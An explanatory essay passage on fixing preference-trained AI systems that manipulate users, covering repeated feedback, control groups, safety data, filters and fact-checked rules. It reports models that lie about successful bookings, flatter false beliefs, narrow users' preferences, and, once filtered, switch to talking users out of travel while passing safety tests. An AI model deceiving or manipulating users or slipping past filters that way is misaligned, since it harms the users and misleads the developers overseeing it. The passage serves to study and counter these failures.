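Collecting new choices can correct errors that can't be found in the original record. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new feedback in $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning, instead of once, raises the final true score in proportion to $\ln k$. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen. More rounds wouldn't remove the loss from random error.

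The new choices should involve what the optimised system produces. Maya could compare its latest digest with one from the original model, without knowing which is which. General tests are a poor substitute. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and standard benchmarks also missed the change that Zhang and colleagues found. Some of the choices should come weeks later, because most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes.

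The service could train the interviewer on choices that Maya made before the interview. The interviewer's questions can't change those choices, so it would have no incentive to make her more predictable. The drawback is that the interviewer would lose points for helping her reach a better view.

Repeat interviews would catch ordinary changes, such as Maya giving up tennis. They are less useful for dealing with changes that the system caused because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, Bob the believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. The service would need to compare regular users with a randomly chosen group who had gone some time without personalisation. If only the regular users' preferences had narrowed, the system would be the likely cause. Krueger and colleagues tried a more technical remedy, rotating learners between separate groups of users so that no learner could benefit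 from the changes it caused. This worked in their minimal tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Rules that outrank preferences

A developer can also forbid some behaviour even if users like it. Williams and colleagues tried this during training, with mixed results. They added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

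They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that it considered harmful, and in one version they gave it written principles to apply. This often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise rule, which uses the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. This keeps the model as close as possible to the one that training would otherwise have produced. To apply the rule, a developer must be able to detect when a reply agrees with a false belief, which is feasible when the belief is about arithmetic but much harder when it is about a quarrel between friends.

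Rules should work best where a program can check them against facts. The booking software logs whether a booking went through, so a program can compare the assistant's claim with the log and block a false one, whatever rating the user would have given it. The news service could likewise require a correction to appear whenever an article Maya has read turns out to be wrong, even if her record shows that she dislikes corrections. But no log records whether the assistant has talked her out of a trip she would have enjoyed.
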